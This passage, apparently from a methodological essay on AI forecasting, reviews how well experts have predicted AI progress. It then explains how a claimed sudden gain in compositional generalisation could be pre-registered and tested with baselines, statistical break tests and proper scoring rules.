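The solution of famous open problems is the hardest case to classify. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of mathematical questions, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert probability of 60% that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years.

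AI had previously solved no such open problems, so forecasters had no trend to misjudge on that measure. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. If both depend on the same ability, FrontierMath scores were a usable warning and he again misjudged the rate of progress. If new insights require a separate ability, the forecasters missed an abrupt change. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing earlier models on easier open problems to see whether their success rate had been rising.

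### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an especially rapid path to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later data raised this estimate to about 75%. This slope error is in the opposite direction from Todd's. Most forecasters in the image bet had also expected success too soon.

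Todd and the *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed much more about speed than about whether progress would continue. Averaging a slow and a fast forecast might therefore have worked well in 2025 and 2026, but it would not have helped to foresee an ability that neither forecast included.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and superforecasters the same questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who took part in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate as well as AI, so this result does not contradict Todd's finding that experts did better on AI.

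Murphy and colleagues ran a newer panel, which Todd joined. They found that roughly half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median can suggest agreement where there is little. Good Judgment, which works with superforecasters, makes a related complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* about a February 2026 round that asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. It objects to calling their answers "bullish" and says the full report was more nuanced than the institute's summary.

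Five months later the institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and had suspected they might be the wrong tool. His mistake was to expect a limit, rather than to underestimate the rate of improvement. Models had kept improving as they used more computation, so he could be wrong without any abrupt jump in their abilities.

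### Few independent cases

These examples are weaker evidence than the same number of independent examples would be, because many share a cause. Todd's forecasts of mathematics, programming and time horizons all depend on the same few companies and the same generation of models. If progress is generally faster than expected, they will all be too low. In two of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside his stated range. Even if the forecasts were independent and his 80% ranges were correct, two or more misses would occur about 26% of the time.

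The historical cases overlap as well. Four of the ten large events came from trends in how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic, and the Great Eastern, which is also on the list, laid the second telegraph cable.

People also choose questions because the answers are in doubt. Suppose 100 AI abilities are improving, 90 of them so predictably that nobody asks about them. If forecasters answer questions about the other ten and get five wrong, their record shows a 50% failure rate, although only 5% of the abilities surprised anyone. AI Impacts' way of choosing trends has a similar effect. Both records can show that surprises happen and what some looked like, but neither reliably shows how often they happen.

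The selection of questions can also hide surprises. Forecasting questions cover only combinations of skills that someone has thought of, so an ability that appeared without any warning would probably be missing from the record. Most longer-range forecasts are also still unresolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions resolving by 2030 should help show how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight. Until then, a good record on next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict when a more distant breakthrough will happen.

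## How a predicted breakthrough could be tested

No result could refute the claim that a sudden gain in compositional generalisation is coming. If nothing happens this year, it may happen next year, and if some score does leap, the forecaster can call that the breakthrough afterwards. To make the claim testable, the forecaster has to fix these things beforehand:

| What to fix | Invented example |
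|---|---|
| Axis | Training compute, for models that one developer trains by the same method |
| Parts | Five text operations, each with its own test |
| Held-out combinations | 400 chains of all five operations, none of them in the training data |
| Score | Exact match on the first attempt, with a published prompt |
| Size and width of the rise | From below 20% to above 80% within a threefold increase in compute |
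| Place and deadline | Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, by the end of 2028 |
| Rival forecast | A smooth curve fitted to the models trained so far |

The rival forecast matters because a rise counts as sudden only compared with what a sceptic would have expected. Suppose, as in the earlier extrapolation example, that results from smaller models suggest every tenfold increase in compute cuts −ln Q by 48%, where Q is the success rate. Under the smooth forecast, going from 20% to 80% would then take about a thousandfold increase in compute. The two forecasts are so far apart that testing a few models at well-chosen levels of compute could show which is right.

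### The independence baseline as a test

Even a confirmed leap might have nothing to do with combining, because the parts could have leapt too. The tester therefore measures each part alone and multiplies the success rates. Five parts at 95% each give a baseline of 0.95⁵, or 77%. In this invented example, two developers each train three models, and their scores on the whole task rise by similar amounts:

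| Model | Developer A: each part | Baseline | Whole task | Developer B: each part | Baseline | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 34% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 59% | 58% | 95% | 77% | 40% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 78% | 95% | 77% | 75% |

Developer A's rise was foreseeable because anyone could have extrapolated the scores on the parts and multiplied them, as the multiplicative hypothesis suggests. Developer B's scores on the parts stayed flat while its score on the combined task improved, so combining the parts was a separate skill. Tests of the parts did not indicate when that skill would appear.

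Both the baseline and the whole-task score contain sampling error. If the tester tries each part and the whole on 100 tasks, the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. With 400 tasks, this falls to about 6. Both sample sizes are large enough to distinguish 40% from 77%, but too small to reliably detect a gap of three or four points.

### Correlated errors

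Errors on different parts of a task often occur together, for example because some tasks are confusing throughout. This can raise accuracy on the whole task above the baseline, but only by a limited amount.

If the parts work as well in combination as they do alone, the whole can't succeed more often than its weakest part or fail more often than the parts' failure rates added together. Five parts that each succeed 95% of the time therefore give the whole a success rate between 75% and 95%, and no correlation between their failures could lower it to 40%. The test is much less informative when the parts are less reliable, because with five parts at 80%, the whole could succeed anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time.

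Correlation between the parts can also hide a failure to combine them. Suppose a model succeeds at all the parts on the same 80% of tasks, but combines them correctly in only 41% of those tasks. Its score on the whole is then 33%, the same as the baseline for independent parts. To reduce this risk, the tester can measure the success rate of each part within each task, multiply the rates for that task, and then average over tasks. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also works task by task, counting the cases where a model gets both steps right separately but the whole wrong.

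Repeated attempts at one task are partly redundant because their results are correlated. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts in METR's data agreed far more often than independent ones would. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, then m attempts are worth about m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, 1,000 attempts are worth about 180 independent ones if they are split evenly among 100 tasks, but the full 1,000 if each is on a different task.

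### Measuring the parts fairly

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states two assumptions behind the baseline for a task with two problems. The model must be as good at each problem in the combined prompt as it is alone, and success on one must not affect success on the other. The paper's experiments show how easily the first assumption can fail. Four DeepSeek models solved the second of two unrelated mathematics problems 36% of the time when the prompt contained nothing about the first problem, and 57% when it included the first problem's answer. The instructions also differed between the prompts, so the added answer may not have caused the improvement. Whatever the cause, if accuracy on both problems in a task shifted this much, the baseline would be 13% with the first kind of prompt and 33% with the second.

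Limits on answer length can also create a false gap. In the same experiments, a model could use up to 10,240 tokens to answer one problem, but had the same limit for answering two problems together.

Another false gap comes from counting the best of several attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two parts 50% of the time, with independent errors. Its chance of solving a given part at least once in four attempts is 94%, so multiplying the rates for the two parts predicts 88% success on the whole task. But the model solves both parts in the same attempt only 25% of the time, which gives it a 68% chance of solving the whole task at least once in four attempts. The prediction is about 20 points too high because it includes cases where the model solves the two parts only in different attempts. The tester should multiply the single-attempt rates first and then allow for repeated attempts.

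In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) applied the baseline to 1,200 pairs of school mathematics problems in which the second problem needs the answer to the first. Most models scored below it. Cheaper models had gaps 2 to 12 times as large as those of more expensive models from the same family, even where the two did about equally well on single problems. To find the cause, the researchers checked separately whether a model still solved the first problem when the second was also in the prompt, and whether it then solved the second. Some models overlooked details of the first problem when the second was present. Many also got the second wrong after solving the first, mostly when the second depended on the first answer.

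Perfect scores on tests of individual skills would not show that a model can combine those skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* points out that a model halfway through a long task is holding several intermediate results and may have to choose which skill to use next. Tests of single skills don't reproduce those conditions, but a tester can come closer by giving the model correct intermediate results and asking only for the next step.

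*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) includes a useful control for testing whether a model fails at combining skills or at the skills themselves. The researchers taught language models small skills, such as shifting a row of digits to the left, by training a separate block of input for each skill and leaving the models unchanged. When a model had to apply two skills in one call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied the first skill in one call and the second skill to the result in another, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. The individual skills and their order therefore worked, and the failure came from applying both at once. In all 27 pairs of digit skills, single-call accuracy was significantly below the baseline in at least two of three seeds.

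The same experiments show that knowing a model has a skill can be too little to forecast whether it can combine that skill with others. The researchers trained a skill alongside particular partner skills, then replaced those partners with separately trained versions of the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% on its own, but median accuracy on the combination fell from 98% to 13% in one model and from 95% to 0.5% in another. These skills are small additions to a finished model, so gaps this large may not occur with skills that a model learns in ordinary training.

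### Rare successes and unlucky runs

When the parts are weak, a model will score zero on an ordinary test whether or not it can combine them. If it succeeds at each of five parts 30% of the time, the baseline for all five together is 0.24%, so a model that matches the baseline should succeed about three times in 1,200 attempts. If it never succeeds, either it is worse at combining than the baseline implies or it was unlucky, since a model that matches the baseline would fail every attempt about 5% of the time. Heavy sampling can therefore reveal a missing ability to combine long before ordinary scores rise above zero.

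Hu and colleagues, who developed this kind of sampling, also found that the success rate on easy questions can reach 100% while the rate on hard ones is still near zero. They suggest fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the predictions. Before testing whether models could name films from emoji, they removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could guess them by chance.

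Developers should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, because a single unlucky run can make an ability look absent. If a fifth of runs at some model size produce a model that can combine what it knows, a developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such model. The forecaster should also state whether the claim is about the average over runs or the one large model that a developer will train.

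### How closely to space the models

Suppose the rise is spread over a threefold increase in compute, and each model uses ten times the compute of the one before. On a logarithmic axis, the rise covers 48% of the distance between neighbouring models, so there is a 52% chance that no model falls inside it and the graph shows a step. The tester could then conclude only that the rise took less than a tenfold increase, which neither confirms nor refutes a claim that it took a threefold one.

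To be sure of at least three models inside the rise, each should use no more than 1.44 times the compute of the one before. Seven models at that spacing cover a ninefold range and together use about three times the compute of the largest. A developer could afford this for small models but hardly for the biggest, where the six smaller models would together use about as much compute as two more frontier-sized runs.

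Testing a claim about training time takes less compute if enough checkpoints were saved during training. Howe tested public checkpoints of the Pythia models for the ability to continue a repeated sequence. One measure of how much the repetition helped rose from 0.02 after 1.07 billion training tokens to 9.7 at the next public checkpoint, after 2.1 billion. The public checkpoints can't show whether the ability appeared within a few steps or grew over the whole interval.

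### A smooth curve or a break

Once there are enough models, a statistical test can compare a smooth curve with one that has a break. On a log-odds scale, steady progress is roughly a straight line. The simplest alternative is a line that changes slope at one point, which adds two constants: the position of the break and the new slope. The extra constants always improve the fit, so the test has to penalise them. A standard criterion for small samples is

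n · ln(mean squared error) + 2k + 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

where n is the number of models on the graph and k is the number of fitted constants, including the size of the noise. The curve with the lower total wins. Here k is 3 for the straight line and 5 for the broken one, which gives these requirements:

| Models on the graph | How many times smaller the broken line's squared error must be |
|---|---|
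| 7 | About 3,000 |
| 8 | 33 |
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.4 |

With six models or fewer, the criterion can't be used for the broken line. Around a dozen is a reasonable minimum, with several on each side of the suspected break. Even these figures are a little lenient, because choosing the best of many possible positions for the break gives the broken line more freedom than an ordinary constant would. A tester can correct for this by simulating many data sets from the smooth curve and counting how often the broken line scores better on the criterion by chance. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so the tester should fit the counts of successes directly when these occur.

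Snell and colleagues, whose forecasts rely on fine-tuning, report a 5th-to-95th percentile range for the point where their fitted curve starts to rise. Their formula always contains a bend, so fitting it can locate the bend but can't show that a curve with a bend describes the data better than a smooth one.

A partial-credit score helps show whether a break comes from strict scoring. Alpay and Alakkad, who argue that sudden gains are effects of scoring, wrote in advance that a jump in the continuous score itself would count against their view. They also tested nine language models on six problems that each require two numbers. Eight models got no problem fully right and the ninth got all six, which they attribute to the strict score. But on their own partial-credit score, none of the eight earned more than 1 point out of 6, and the ninth earned 6. Strict scoring can't explain that gap, but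 the gap isn't good evidence of a break either, because the models came from five laboratories and no model fell between the ninth and the rest.

### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance of yes is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

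Suppose a developer will train three larger models, and two forecasters estimate the probability that each will score above 50% on the held-out combinations. One expects a smooth rise and gives 30%, 50% and 70%. The other expects a jump at the third model and gives 5%, 10% and 90%.

| Which models pass | Smooth forecast, average score | Jump forecast, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the third | 0.143 | 0.008 |
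| The second and third | 0.143 | 0.274 |
| None | 0.277 | 0.274 |

The forecaster who predicted the jump does far better if it comes when predicted, and much worse if it comes one model early. One series is weak evidence because its three outcomes depend on each other. Several unrelated groups of combinations would make a better test.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. The logarithmic score, −ln p, gives 4.6 and 6.9, so it suits claims about surprises better. But it is infinite if a forecaster gave zero probability to an event that happened, so forecasters should agree on a minimum probability.

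A third kind of score, which Nguyen and Fithian also use, is suited to decisions. A developer might plan to add safeguards whenever the predicted chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 10%. The penalty is then 0.1 for a false alarm and 0.9 for a missed warning. Every proper score for yes-or-no questions is a weighted mixture of scores like this with different thresholds. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their predictions, they put each family of similar tasks entirely in the fitting data or entirely in the test data. The same precaution makes sense for combinations, since two that share four of their five parts barely count as separate tests.

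### Leaks, graders and better prompts

The combinations used for the test must stay out of the training data, which is easiest for someone who controls that data. Uselis and colleagues arranged two concepts in a grid and chose how many pairings each value would have in training. With ten colours and ten shapes, if each colour is paired with three shapes and each shape with three colours, the training set covers 30 combinations and leaves 70 for the test. They also found that pairs such as "melted apple" are rare or missing in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. Outsiders can look for such gaps only if they know which data a developer used.

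For a commercial model, the safest test items are those a program generates at random after training ends. The forecaster can publish the program when registering the claim. For a fixed set of questions, the forecaster can publish a digital fingerprint of the file and release the file itself when the claim is settled. Hosseini and colleagues checked for leaks by changing a number in the second problem of each pair so that the old answer was wrong. Most models did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, so memorised answers were probably not a major factor.

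A test item can also credit a model with combining two operations when it has applied only one, if that one happens to give the right answer. *When Skills Fail to Compose* avoided this in its main digit comparison by using only inputs for which the possible shortcuts give different answers.

Kearns mentions wrong answer keys, selective reporting and the effect of trivial rewording among the known problems with benchmarks. Selective reporting is a particular danger here. Someone who tests 40 combinations for a break, with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect two breaks even if all progress is smooth. The forecaster should therefore register the full list of combinations, publish every result, and require stronger evidence from each test when running many of them.

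The grading disputes over the image bet show why the rules need to cover borderline cases as well. Before any results exist, the forecasters could agree on verdicts for a set of sample answers and name the graders and a person to break ties. Graders should not know which model produced an answer. Where a program can check answers, people should still review a sample in case the program becomes less accurate as the models improve.

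Prompting methods invented after registration are harder to handle. One solution is to settle two forecasting questions instead of one. The first tests the model, with the prompt, tools, number of attempts and token limit fixed. The second tests what people can do with the model, using any method available by the deadline. If only the second score jumps, the rules should require rerunning the older models with the new method. If the older models' scores jump too, the gain came from the method.

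### Attempts so far

Howe's forecasts come closest to this standard. They used an early change inside small networks to predict when the networks would be able to continue a repeated sequence. In the first set of runs, the change appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the training time. Before training new networks, Howe published a rule that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the change. The forecast was right for all 10 networks with a different width and less repetition in their data, and for 9 of 10 that learned a different artificial language.

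A rule that the ability would follow the sign by a fixed number of steps failed when Howe changed the learning rate or the number of examples per step, because either change could more than double the gap. Across 80 runs, the sign appeared after about 84% of the steps needed to gain the ability. A new rule based on this proportion was right for all five networks in a further blind test, but it was easier to satisfy. For a sign at step 5,000, the ability could arrive anywhere between steps 5,550 and 6,800 and the prediction would still count as right.

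Two other features of this work are worth copying. Howe trained 33 networks that could not gain the ability, to count false alarms, and published a list of failed predictions. One failure was in the choice of score. Howe had planned to judge warning signs by how well they ranked the networks from earliest to latest, but a simple rule based on loss ranked the networks equally well and gave only 50 steps of notice. A registered forecast should therefore also specify how early the warning must come.

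Other attempts meet some of the conditions. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues predicted its score on short programming problems, and they report an error of 0.05%.

| Attempt | What it fixed beforehand | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Howe | Rule, range, pass mark and false-alarm test | Combinations of skills, large models, an outside registrar |
| Hu and colleagues | Score of a larger model | Separate tests of the parts, held-out combinations |
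| OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts | Scores on groups of problems | Problems that small models never solved, published error figures |
| *When Skills Fail to Compose* | Some decision rules, in internal records | Any forecast for later or larger models |
| Alpay and Alakkad | A result that would count against their view | Related models at closely spaced sizes |
| The image bet | Prompts, deadline and number of passes | Tests of the parts, agreed grading standards |

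None of these attempts combined a baseline, calculated from how well models handle each part separately, with a dated forecast for a larger model. A developer could do this at modest cost with a series of small models, since most of the extra work is in testing them. For frontier models, outsiders would also need the developer to disclose training compute and enough about the training data to show which combinations are new to the model. An independent organisation could hold the forecast and the test items until the model is ready.
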